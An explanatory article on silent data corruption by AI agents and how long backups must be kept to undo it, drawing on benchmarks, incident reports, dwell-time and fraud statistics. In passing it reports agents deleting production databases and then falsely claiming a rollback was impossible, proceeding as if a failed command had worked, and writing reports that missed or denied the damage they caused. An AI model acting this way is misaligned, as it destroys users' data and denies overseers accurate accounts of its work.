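# Silent data corruption by AI agents and how long backups must be kept to undo it

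## How a good backup can expire before an error is noticed

*Silent corruption* is a wrong change to data that raises no error and leaves the data looking valid. For instance, an AI agent might file a current contract among the expired ones, or copy one customer's tax code onto another customer's record. An organisation can normally undo such a mistake by restoring an older copy of its data. But organisations delete old copies on a schedule, and if nobody notices the mistake before the last good copy is deleted, the correct data may no longer exist anywhere.

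### What an agent can change

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and other software carries them out. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies list what such a system needs: information about its task, a goal, a model that picks the next step, tools such as a database client, and privileges, which are the permissions that determine what the tools may touch. An agent with write access is allowed to change data as well as read it. The agencies observe that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage, for example by giving an email assistant write access to any inbox. They advise using agents only for low-risk tasks without sensitive data. An organisation that followed this advice strictly would have little need for longer backup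 retention, which matters for agents that work on customer records, contracts and accounts.

A wrong write by an AI agent is hard to spot because the usual automatic checks test the form of the data. A database can reject a letter in a numeric field or an order that belongs to no customer, but it accepts a plausible wrong number. In *Remediation*, an essay on recovering from agents' mistakes, Vanlightly notes that an agent's results can be structurally correct and pass validation while their content is badly wrong, and that other software may then act on them. The system's log doesn't help much either, because the agent had permission to make the change and the entry looks like any other.

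The *onset* is the moment of the first wrong write. The *detection latency* is the time from onset until someone notices that the data is wrong.

### Copies, and why organisations delete them

*Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), a public draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a backup as data that a system periodically copies from the storage in daily use to another set of devices. A snapshot takes up less space because it stores only the portions of the data that have changed relative to a base, but it is often useless if the base is lost. Replication writes the same data to two or more places, at once or after a short delay, so that a second site can take over when the first fails.

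Many databases also keep a log of every change. Replaying the log on top of an older copy can restore the database to any moment within a set number of past days, which is called *point-in-time recovery*. Google's engineers call this "time-travel", according to *Data Integrity*, a chapter of the company's book on running large services.

A *restore point* is a past state of the data that an organisation can still restore, whether from a backup, a snapshot or a log. The *recovery window* is the age of the oldest restore point. The engineers at Google warn that changes to program code and database layout can make older backups unusable, so the window may be shorter than the retention period in the backup policy. They also distinguish backups, which an application can load again, from archives, which it cannot. Seven years of transaction records in an auditor's archive therefore do not give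 a seven-year recovery window.

A retention policy sets how long each copy is kept. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a policy that keeps 48 hourly snapshots and 30 daily backups. Many schedules also use *thinning*, which keeps fewer restore points as they age, for example daily, then weekly, then monthly.

The obvious reason to delete backups is storage cost. Snapshots take up capacity that live data could use, and they save less space the faster the data changes. Old copies are also a security risk because data can leak from each one, so Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend removing obsolete snapshots and replicas. The British data protection regulator, the ICO, also expects organisations to erase or anonymise personal data that they no longer need. *Retention*, part of the ICO's audit guidance, adds that an organisation without a written schedule may keep personal information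 for longer than necessary and so breach UK GDPR, the country's data protection law.

These schedules also assume that the newest copy is the best one. Chandramouli and Hibbard remark that a later backup often makes an earlier one obsolete. That is true when a disk fails or a building burns down, because the newest copy is missing the least data. The usual planning target, the recovery point objective, follows the same idea. It states how much recent data an organisation can tolerate losing, counted back from the moment of the disruption. If the limit is five minutes, the system takes a snapshot at least every five minutes. The target determines how often to make copies but not how long to keep them. With silent corruption, the newest copy may well be the worst one, and nobody knows when the disruption took place.

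### Fifty days of copies, eighty days of latency

Storware's *AI Agents and Data Loss* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent misclassifies documents for two months, overwriting some records or flagging them for deletion. The problem surfaces on day 80, but the organisation keeps its copies for only 50 days, so those made before the errors began have already expired. Storware sells backup software and so has an interest in long retention, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

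Suppose a backup system copies everything each morning before the agent starts work, keeps each copy until it is 50 days old, and deletes it the next morning. Day 0 is the onset, and the agent's two months run from day 0 to day 59.

| Day | What happens | Oldest copy left | Agent's errors in that copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system makes its morning copy; the agent then misfiles its first document | 50 days before onset | None |
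| 50 | Nobody has noticed anything | Day 0 | None |
| 51 | The system deletes the day-0 copy on schedule | Day 1 | One day's |
| 60 | The agent has stopped | Day 10 | Ten days' |
| 80 | Someone recognises the error | Day 30 | Thirty days' |

A *clean copy* is a restore point from before the corruption began. In this case the last one was made on the morning of day 0, and for fifty days the organisation could have used it to roll everything back. On day 51 the system deleted it, as the policy required. From then on, all of the organisation's fifty or so daily copies were corrupt.

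The oldest copy on day 80 is from day 30 and already contains thirty days of misfiling. If the agent misfiled a document on day 45, an engineer can retrieve the correct version from the day-30 copy. If the agent misfiled it on day 12, every surviving copy has the wrong classification, because the last correct copy expired on day 63, a few days after the agent had stopped. A document that someone purged on day 20 because the agent had flagged it is in no copy at all. If the agent worked at a steady pace, about half of what it misfiled has no correct version left in the backups. Restoring the day-30 copy outright would discard fifty days of everybody else's correct work, so engineers have to merge the old data into the new, which in Google's experience makes a restore significantly more complicated.

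The case is an example of *creeping corruption*, which continues over days or weeks, so each successive backup contains more of it. Google contrasts "creeping" losses, such as ten rows a minute for several weeks, with a "big bang" that reduces a million rows to ten within one minute. Creeping corruption at least leaves some backups partly sound. If the agent had misfiled everything in one bulk update on day 0, every backup from day 1 onwards would contain all the damage, and the backups available on day 80 could not repair any of it.

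Whether a clean copy survives depends on two lengths of time, both counted back from the moment of recognition. The onset lies back by the detection latency, *L*. The oldest restore point lies back by the recovery window, *W*. That restore point predates the onset only if

*L* < *W*

In the case above, *L* is 80 days and *W* is 50. Recognising the corruption on day 45 would have met the condition with less than a week to spare. An organisation with so little time left needs an *expiry hold*, an order that stops all scheduled deletion of backups and logs while a suspected corruption is investigated. Otherwise the clean copy may expire during the investigation.

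The organisation can also act in advance, by checking better to shorten *L* or by keeping backups longer to lengthen *W*. Longer retention need not apply to every copy. Storware suggests adding monthly and quarterly copies so that restore points reach back at least several months. A more selective option is a *pinned snapshot*, which someone takes before an agent's run and keeps, whatever its age, until they have checked the run's results.

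Errors can go unnoticed for weeks or months even when no AI agent is involved. When Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries, the most challenging kind involved low-grade corruption or deletion that was discovered weeks to months after the faulty software went into use. In one case, Google first ran a redesigned program for deleting unwanted music files on 6 February 2012. On 6 March a user complained that Google Music was skipping tracks, and engineers at first suspected a streaming fault. By 8 March they knew that the program had wrongly removed about 600,000 audio references belonging to 21,000 users. A 50-day backup window would have covered the delay of about a month, but tape backups held only 436,223 of the tracks. The program had deleted the other 161,000 or so before any backup ran, so no retention period could have saved them. Google recovered most of those from the music store's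 originals and asked users' devices to upload the rest again.

### Why replicas and immutable copies do not help

Some organisations answer questions about backups by saying that their data already exists in several places, a reply that engineers at Google call "classic but flawed". Replicas that synchronise automatically receive a corrupt row as quickly as a good one, probably before anyone has isolated the problem. Amazon's Aurora database typically copies a change to another region of the world in under a second, according to AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud*. In the inequality, such a replica has a recovery window of about a second.

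AWS tells customers that continuous replication may not protect them against corruption unless they also keep old versions of the data or have point-in-time recovery. It gives the same advice for its most expensive setup, in which several sites serve users at the same time. A replica that deliberately lags by an hour helps only if someone notices the error within that hour.

An immutable backup is a copy that nobody can alter or erase until a set period has passed. Storware recommends such copies as a defence against agents, and they work well against an agent that reaches the backup system and starts deleting. But the backup system copies whatever the database contains, including wrong classifications, and immutability then preserves those errors. Integrity checks do not reveal them. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe immutable storage that verifies its contents with a hash, a short fingerprint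 computed from the data. A matching hash shows only that a copy has not changed since the system wrote it, so the corrupt day-30 copy would pass every time. An immutable copy can also expire once its lock ends, and a 50-day lock on the day-0 copy would have run out a month before anyone wanted it.

Attackers can deliberately wait for good backups to expire. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe an adversary who interferes with the backup process so that new copies are useless, then waits until the only sound copies are too old before damaging the live data. Security reports use *dwell time* for the time from an intruder's entry until someone detects the intrusion. Dwell time can start earlier than detection latency, because an intruder may be inside for weeks before changing any data.

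### Loud deletions and faulty chips

The best-known accidents with agents are deletions, which people notice within minutes. A coding agent erased the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Vanlightly describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked, and each move then destroyed a file. When the agent listed the old folder, it was empty, and the user saw at once that his files were gone.

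When a deletion is noticed immediately, the newest backup is the one to restore, and the age of the oldest hardly matters. Recovery depends on whether a recent copy was out of the agent's reach. An organisation can therefore be well prepared for deletion but unable to undo silent corruption. Hourly copies kept for two days in a locked store would protect very well against a nine-second deletion, but they would not have helped recover the misfiled documents.

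Engineers also use "silent data corruption" for a hardware fault, and most search results for the term are about that. A defective processor computes a wrong result without any sign of an error. Google's *Silent Data Corruption* gives the example of a chip that adds 1 and 1 and gets 3. Meta (2025) reports a rate of about one fault per thousand devices, and a case in which a single computation error led to missing rows in a data-processing program's output. The effects can take weeks or months to show, much like those of an agent's error.

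Chip tests can catch the hardware faults that corrupt data, but not an agent's mistakes. Meta tests its machines for bad chips, with one set of tests covering the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, and isolates the machines that fail. The same calculation on a sound machine then gives the right answer. When an agent writes a wrong value on healthy hardware, every chip test passes, and repeating the write on another machine stores the same wrong value. To find the error, someone has to check the value against its source, such as by reading the signed contract or asking the customer.

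## What agents get wrong in records, configurations and datasets

An agent can damage data without causing an error. It can misfile a contract, change a value, lose a field, link a record to the wrong partner, add an entry for something that never happened, or alter a setting in a way that does no harm until later.

### Six kinds of wrong write

The simplest error is an altered value. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) gives the example of a recipe in which 200 grams of butter become 800. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports a false value in a live system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results over WhatsApp and Discord. One job asks a language model for a weekly review. When that call failed, a fallback routine assembled a review from leftover headings, and an ordinary script, not the model,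 recorded in the job's status file that a model had written it. The output passed casual inspection for weeks.

Agents that merge or classify records wrongly put correct content in the wrong place. One test by Laban and colleagues uses the accounts of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model splits the ledger into one file per expense category and later merges the files back in date order. If it puts a train ticket under office supplies, the entry is still valid and the total is still right. In 14,973 trials, GPT 5.2 scored significantly lower on tasks that involved classification or splitting and merging, although the correlations were small (about −0.08).

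Agents can also introduce errors into datasets. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes database queries that run without errors but group the data by the wrong key, and a clinical analysis that selects patients by the date of their visit instead of the date of diagnosis. The errors last if the agent saves the result as a new dataset and other people build on it.

When a model omits one field, the fields after it can end up in the wrong place. In Wu's system, a program read a model's output by position, with three lines per entry. The model occasionally left out a line, which moved every later field up by one, so the user received messages with a separator string as the title. A street name in a field for towns would be much easier to overlook than a separator in a title.

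Sometimes an agent's update fails silently. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) examines code that language models write for databases with business rules, such as a limit of five advisees per instructor. In 40 of 60 trials, the model attached the rule to the write as a condition, so a write that broke the rule changed no rows and raised no error. In another 15 trials, the code raised an error. After a silent failure, the old value stays in place, and the agent may continue as if it had replaced it.

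A reference links one record to another, such as an order to a customer, and it can point to a customer who exists but is the wrong one. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides, gives an example of a similar error. GPT-5.5 reproduced a diagram's shapes and labels almost perfectly but pointed nearly every arrow backwards, so the slide showed the reverse of the published computation. The slide earned 22 of 25 points for editability and 10 of 30 for its meaning.

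An agent can also send the right command to the wrong database. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents routine tasks in a simulated shop that had both live data and a test copy. On Valkey, a database in which every connection starts in the same numbered section, 23 of the 57 trials with data loss came from a command meant to empty the test copy that emptied the live data instead. People would notice an empty shop quickly, but a price update made in the wrong copy would be harder to notice.

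Invented entries often begin with an ordinary fault. A nightly job in Wu's system asks a model to find common themes in about 290 notes. One malformed character broke a request, and the system cached the error messages in place of the notes' content. The model then wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Another job announced the public release of a software version that existed only in the project's internal change log. Invented entries leave the existing records intact, so people can delete them if they can tell which ones are invented.

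Finally, an agent can change a setting that causes damage later, without altering any records. An agent in Wu's system saved its "task complete" notes in HEARTBEAT.md, which looked like a scratch file. The agent framework reserves that name for a control file, and any text in it switched the assistant to a mode in which it answered every message with a fixed acknowledgement. The messaging gateway strips out that acknowledgement before delivery, so the user got no replies for 13 hours, although every component was working as designed.

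Retention settings are the most dangerous of these for backups. Many databases have a time-to-live setting, which deletes rows that reach a given age. If an agent shortens that age to free up disk space, the database keeps deleting good rows on schedule, while the rows that remain are all correct. Kaya and colleagues list this as delayed damage in their catalogue of 22 database mistakes, but their scripted tests covered only relational databases, for which they marked it as not applicable.

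Their trials with live agents did produce a closely related loss. In 215 of the 392 trials that ended in permanent loss, the agents had destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. One task told them to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the copy. A real shop could keep trading after such a deletion and discover it only when it needed the backup.

### DELEGATE-52 and its round trips

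These examples do not show how often agents make such errors. In April 2026, Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research published DELEGATE-52, a test that measures how much damage builds up when a model edits the same document many times. It covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, genealogy and music notation, and has 310 work environments. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often less than a word), five to ten editing tasks, and some related documents that the model does not need.

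A test of editing usually requires a correct answer for every task, and experts in 52 fields would need a long time to write them. The team instead paired each task with its reverse. For example, the model splits the Hack Club ledger by category and then merges it again. If it makes no mistakes, the result is the original ledger. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how similar the reconstructed document is to the original.

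The comparison is based on content rather than wording. For each field, the team wrote a program that splits a document into its parts. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

Each run consists of ten round trips, or 20 edits, and each trip starts from the document that the last one produced, so any damage carries over. The model begins every edit in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. An automated review of 12,409 steps found that the models had attempted all or part of the instruction in 93.8% of them, so low scores mostly reflect mistakes rather than refusals.

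The team tested 19 models. The table shows six of them, with scores from April 2026. The last column gives the share of runs in which the document lost 10 points or more in at least one round trip.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a drop of 10+ points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
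| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The three strongest models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Short trials predicted long-run results poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but nearly 16 points apart after 20.

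The results also depended on the kind of document. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, passed in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models handled repetitive, highly structured files better than prose, but they still damaged business records. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, documents in the Structured Records group averaged 91.5, against 95.6 for code and configuration files.

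Scores were lower on larger documents, and the gap grew with every edit. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered its score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after twenty. Removing the unneeded documents raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8. In runs extended to 100 edits, its score fell to 58.7 and was still declining, though more slowly.

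Models' final scores were around 20 points higher when they repeated the same pair of edits ten times than when they worked through different tasks. On the same set of documents, GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 with repeated edits and 66.9 with different tasks. An agent that makes one kind of change to short records should therefore do less damage than a general assistant that reorganises long files.

Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models simple tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by about 6 points on average. The two newest, GPT 5.2 and GPT 5.4, lost only about 3 points each, with GPT 5.4 falling from 71.5 to 68.3. The models had to process two to five times as much input with the tools. Running code can let an agent change part of a file without rewriting all of it, but the models often still wrote out files directly.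 GPT 5.4 used code much more often than the older GPT 4.1.

The results apply best to agents that maintain documents, spreadsheets and configuration files, because a model that rewrites a whole file can alter any line in it. A database command that changes one customer's address does not touch the other customers' records.

### Large mistakes that keep the document's shape

Most of the damage in DELEGATE-52 came from a few large mistakes. Laban and colleagues found that round trips lowering a document's score by at least 10 points, often by 10 to 30, accounted for about 80% of all the damage by GPT 5.4 and an even larger share for every other model. Since a round trip consists of two edits, the test cannot show which one went wrong. In the other rounds, the models often reproduced the document almost perfectly. The stronger models made about as many small errors as the others, but their large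 failures came later and in fewer runs.

This pattern makes it risky to check an agent's early work and then trust the rest. Only 13.7% of the runs with Claude Opus 4.6 had a large drop in the first round trip, but about half had one by the tenth. In the backups, a mistake that causes such a drop resembles a "big bang" more than creeping corruption.

Stronger models also damage documents in a different way. Weak models mostly delete content, while strong ones mostly alter it. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting the elements in a document, such as the entries in a ledger. If *c* is the fraction of the original number of entries still present (at most 1) and *s* is the score on a scale from 0 to 1, then

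deletion = 1 − *c*, and corruption = *c* − *s*

If a ledger has 100 entries and the model returns 97 and scores 0.85, then 0.03 of the loss is deletion and the other 0.12 is corruption. In the 38 fields where such a count makes sense, deletion accounted for 70–73% of the damage by GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22–27% of the damage by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The method is weak because it compares only the number of entries. If a model drops three real entries and invents three others, the count stays at 100 and the method classifies the whole loss as corruption. In a second analysis, the team labelled individual failures by type and found a difference in the same direction, but a much smaller one. Deletion made up 28% of the labelled failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT 4o.

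Deleted content is easier to notice than altered content. The file gets shorter, the number of rows falls, searches for the missing record find nothing, and programs that need it may stop with an error. After an alteration, the number of rows is the same and every link still leads somewhere, so nothing draws attention to the error. Even GPT 5.4, when judging the damage, agreed only moderately with the specialised scoring programs. A better model may therefore make fewer mistakes but still leave the ones that take longest to find.

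### Microsoft's clarification and newer models

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published later to clarify the paper, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of delegated work with little checking between steps. It reports losses of roughly 19–34% over 20 edits for strong models, and less than 1% on average in Python. The test used a simplified set of tools, and the team argues that production systems can reduce the damage with verification steps, field-specific software and human oversight. The team adds that the scores do not measure whether a model completed a task or satisfied its users.

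Those are fair limits on the result, but the clarification gives no measurements of production systems, and Microsoft sells such systems. An organisation can rely on the argument only if it has the checks. An agent that writes to a database overnight, with nobody reviewing the changes, works in conditions much closer to the stress test than to a supervised system.

The scores are also getting old, as companies have released stronger models since GPT 5.4 came out in March 2026. The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4.

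*WordEval* (2026), a later test of editing in Microsoft Word, includes a newer model. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, passed 87.1% of the cases, while three human participants averaged 82.8% and the other seven systems scored between 44.5% and 66.7%. WordEval tests whether a system carries out a request correctly, while DELEGATE-52 measures how a document fares over 20 successive edits, so their scores are not directly comparable. The WordEval result suggests that a good agent can now match people on this kind of work but still fails about one case in eight. The reversed arrows in ReFigBench also came from a model newer than GPT 5.4.

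### How errors add up over many updates

Laban and colleagues measured how much of a document survives. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, September 2026) measures how often agents complete a whole task without failing as tasks get longer. It covers 10,664 runs and nine models, of which three are commercial and six are open, with between 1.2 and 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

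Mittal designed four kinds of artificial task. In the first three, the agent tracks account balances through a series of operations, follows a variable through many changes, or edits a short text step by step. In the fourth, it calls a tool to move along a hidden chain, and must look at each link to learn where to go next. A simulator provides the right answer, so no person or model has to judge the result.

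If every step succeeds with probability *r*, independently of the others, a task with *H* steps succeeds with probability *r*^*H*. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right completes a two-step task 90% of the time but a 16-step task only 44% of the time. This geometric decline fitted the data best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success held steady up to a certain task length and then fell sharply.

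The decline was steepest in the task with the hidden chain. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two steps, but with 16 steps none succeeded in more than a third of its trials. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two and four steps, but only 13% of the time with 16. In the other three kinds of task, Mittal also varied how much of the earlier conversation the agent could see. Showing the agent less made the decline steeper, which suggests that the number of steps matters more than the amount of text.

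The general pattern is credible, but the exact numbers should be treated with caution. Most of the models are small or old, and the commercial ones include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. All the success rates for the hidden chain are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each came from only 15 trials. Accuracy also fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long task to 0.44 in the last third, so the steps were not equally reliable. Mittal's projections to other benchmarks do not follow from the formula. With an average reliability of 0.61 per step, the study predicts 42% success at eight steps, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

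Results on DELEGATE-52 are a further reason not to extrapolate. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 94.2% of the content in its first round trip and had 73.1% left at the end. If it had lost the same share each time, it would have had about 55% left.

Agents that update records usually do many small separate jobs, where a mistake in one record does not spoil the next. The useful figure is then the expected number of wrong records, which is the number of updates multiplied by the error rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 updates a day and gets 99.9% of them right. It will write

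1,000 × 0.001 = 1

wrong record a day on average. The chance of a day with no error at all is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and the chance of an error-free week is less than 0.1%. With 99% correct updates, the agent would write ten wrong records a day. The 99.9% is an assumption for the sake of the example, and an organisation should replace it with a rate from a sample of its own data.

The organisation in the earlier example kept its backups for 50 days. In that time, such an agent would write about 50 wrong records among 50,000 updates, and every copy made after the first week would almost certainly contain some of them. But each record has its own onset, as each misfiled document did, so the condition *L* < *W* applies to each record separately. The errors may also come in clusters. After years without a mistake, an agent could misunderstand an instruction and corrupt a thousand records in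 one morning, and no one could predict this from the average rate.

### Cases that people found late

Few published accounts describe an agent writing wrong data that someone discovered much later. Wu reviewed earlier studies of agent failures and found none that focused on how long such failures stay hidden and who notices them. Most of those studies examine test runs, which end before a failure can stay hidden for weeks.

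Wu's own study covers 22 incidents in the assistant system between 9 April and 2 June 2026. In each, something was going wrong while all the automatic indicators showed a healthy system. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. Although the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks, about 70% of the failures were found because a person noticed something odd in its output.

Few of the 22 cases are strictly silent corruption. Most involve ordinary software faults around the models, such as a job that nobody had scheduled or a warning that never reached anyone. In the 60-day case, the backups failed because the operating system denied the backup job access to an external disk. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that were recorded as normal during the investigation. No agent had damaged any data, but anyone relying on those backups would have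 had a two-month gap.

The study covers a single system with one human operator. The operator classified the incidents with an AI coding assistant, and no independent reviewer checked the classification. The study includes only incidents with a completed investigation, so it necessarily omits failures that are still hidden, as Wu points out.

Kaya and colleagues open their study with three real incidents, all of them deletions, including the PocketOS case. In July 2025 an agent from Replit deleted the production database of an application that the founder of SaaStr was building, then claimed that a rollback was impossible, although the rollback worked. In February 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club and its automated snapshots. The data was recovered a day later from a snapshot that AWS held internally.

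Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gives a much larger number, 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data-security software, including a product for overseeing agents, so it benefits from a high count. Both a nine-second deletion and a wrong value that went unnoticed for months would qualify, so the count cannot be used to estimate how common silent corruption is.

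Silent cases are probably under-reported, since someone has to notice an error before reporting it, and agents do not always disclose the damage they cause. In the study by Kaya and colleagues, agents left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials in which they caused damage, mostly because they ran out of turns first. At least 4% of the reports they did write missed the change or denied it. These were small models, and stronger ones may report better.

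Even when someone finds a wrong value, they may not trace it to an agent. A wrong tax code looks the same whether a colleague mistyped it or an agent copied it from another customer. By the time anyone checks, the log that could show who or what entered it may have expired.

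## Estimating how long an error will go unnoticed

Anyone who sets a retention period can look up the organisation's recovery window but has to estimate its detection latency, because nobody knows when an error began until someone finds it. The organisation's own calendar is the best of three guides, because it shows when a wrong value would next cause trouble for someone. Figures from fraud investigations are the next best. People often use intruder dwell time, which security firms publish every year, but it was never meant to describe mistakes in data.

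### Intruder dwell time

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by the security firm in 2025. The global median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In 2011, the first year of the series, it was 416 days.

Half of all intrusions last longer than the median, and some last much longer. In Mandiant's data, about 38% lasted more than 30 days and about 12% more than six months. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false or stolen identities to earn money for their government. Several of these workers stayed for more than a year. Mandiant attributes the rise in the global median largely to espionage and the North Korean workers.

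Dwell time also depends on who notices the intrusion. The table compares all intrusions with ransomware attacks, in which the attacker encrypts an organisation's files and demands money to unlock them.

| Who noticed | All intrusions: share | All intrusions: median | Ransomware: share | Ransomware: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 9 days | 41% | 12 days |
| An outsider, such as the police | 34% | 25 days | 15% | 8 days |
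| The attacker, by announcing it | 14% | 7 days | 44% | 5 days |
| All cases | 100% | 14 days | 100% | 9 days |

Another security firm, Sophos, reports a much lower figure. *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, with a median dwell time of three days. More than two-thirds of those cases came from customers whose systems Sophos already monitors, with a median of two days. Among organisations that hired its incident-response team, the median was five days, or six without ransomware cases. Most of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees.

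The same measure can therefore give 3 days or 14 days, depending on whose cases it includes. Neither figure is much help in estimating detection time at an organisation that nobody is monitoring, and most business records are not monitored for wrong values that look plausible.

### Why ransomware figures transfer badly to agents' errors

Ransomware attackers have to announce themselves to get paid. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, after a median of five days. Those five days measure how long attackers took to prepare, so they can't be used to estimate how long the victim would have taken to notice. No ransomware case lasted more than a year, whereas about 7% of the other intrusions did.

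A wrong tax code can stay in a customer's record until someone has a reason to question it. A ransom note reveals a ransomware attack, and each action an intruder takes, such as logging in from a new place or copying files, gives security software another chance to raise an alarm. An agent's error comes with no such note, and the wrong value causes no further activity for the software to detect.

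The 50-day window in the example of the misfiled documents was much longer than the nine-day median latency, but it still failed because the error went unnoticed for 80 days.

An agent's errors are easier to trace than an intruder's changes. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a shorter edition for executives, describes attackers who clear system logs and disguise the files they have modified. Agents do not normally hide their changes, and most systems log each write with a time and an account name. Once someone suspects an agent, they can usually list everything it changed in a given week, which investigators of an intrusion often cannot do. But the log shortens the latency only if someone checks the entries against the facts. A reviewer who samples the agent's changes every Friday may find a recurring error within days.

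Among the security cases, the North Korean IT workers resemble agents most. They have valid accounts and do ordinary work, so no single login looks wrong. Their median of 122 days is a better comparison than the ransomware figure, but still a loose one, because these workers were trying to stay hidden and are detected through a false identity rather than a false record.

### How long faults in ordinary data stay hidden

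Measured detection times for faults in data are much scarcer than dwell times, but Google has published a few. In its study of 19 data recoveries, the hardest cases surfaced after weeks to months. Google also says that people report or detect most account hijackings and data integrity problems within 60 days. It uses this figure to decide how long to keep deleted data before destroying it, and concludes that there may be little reason to keep it longer than 60 days.

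Sixty days is probably too short for business records. "Most" could mean 55% or 95%, and old backups are needed for the errors that take longer to notice. Google's users also look at their own mail and photos all the time and complain when something is missing. But a supplier's payment terms may go unread for months, and the person who does read them may not know what they should be.

Google's automatic checks are much faster. Gmail runs programs called validators that look for inconsistencies in its stored data, and its developers expect to learn of a new one within 24 hours. The largest validator has too much data to check in a day, so Google splits the work into 10 to 14 parts and runs one part a day. An inconsistency in that data can therefore go unnoticed for up to two weeks.

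These times apply only to errors that contradict other data. Google Drive, for example, checks that the files in storage match the listings in users' folders. An agent that moves a contract into the wrong folder also updates the listing, so the two still match. An organisation with good validators may therefore take a day to detect broken references but many months to detect plausible wrong values, and it should estimate the two times separately.

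### What fraud investigations add

Occupational fraud, in which employees abuse their position to enrich themselves, is a useful comparison because it often leaves false records that look valid. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The fraudster created false transactions in the accounting system in 19% of cases and altered real ones in 14%. Investigators measured the time from the start of the fraud to its detection, which corresponds closely to detection latency.

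The median fraud lasted 12 months before it was uncovered, the same as in the two previous surveys and down from 18 months in 2016. Victims found a third of the frauds within six months and another 23% within a year. About 22% lasted more than two years, and 5% lasted more than five. The median was 18 months for false expense claims, 14 for billing schemes and nine for thefts of cash on hand.

How the fraud came to light made a large difference:

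| How the fraud came to light | Median duration |
|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 6 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 7 months |
| Account reconciliation | 8 months |
| Internal audit, management review or a tip | 12 months |
| External audit | 18 months |
| Notification by the police | 24 months |

ACFE concludes that organisations can uncover fraud up to four times faster with active methods than with passive ones. The table does not quite prove this, because the methods may catch different kinds of fraud. A scheme that monitoring software can recognise might have come to light early anyway. Reconciliation compares the company's books with an outside record such as a bank statement, and many companies do it every month. If the companies in these cases did so, then going by the table's figure for reconciliation, a typical fraud it exposed had already gone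 unnoticed through several earlier rounds. Similarly, half of the frauds that external auditors found had lasted at least 18 months, so in a company with yearly audits they had already gone unnoticed through at least one.

An agent's error may go unnoticed for less time than a fraud, or for longer. Fraudsters cover their tracks, and only 11% of the cases involved no concealment, so an honest mistake should be easier to find. But 43% of the frauds came to light through tips, more than half of them from employees. Colleagues can notice a person's behaviour as well as the books, and 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. An agent won't show signs such as living beyond its means. Fraud also costs a median of $9,400 for every month it continues, and sooner or later someone may miss the money, whereas a document in the wrong category may cause no loss until someone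 needs it.

Twelve months is therefore a reasonable first guess for financial records that an agent changes and nobody specifically checks. This guess is based on analogy, and an organisation can estimate more accurately for any data whose use it understands.

### Finding the next event that would expose the error

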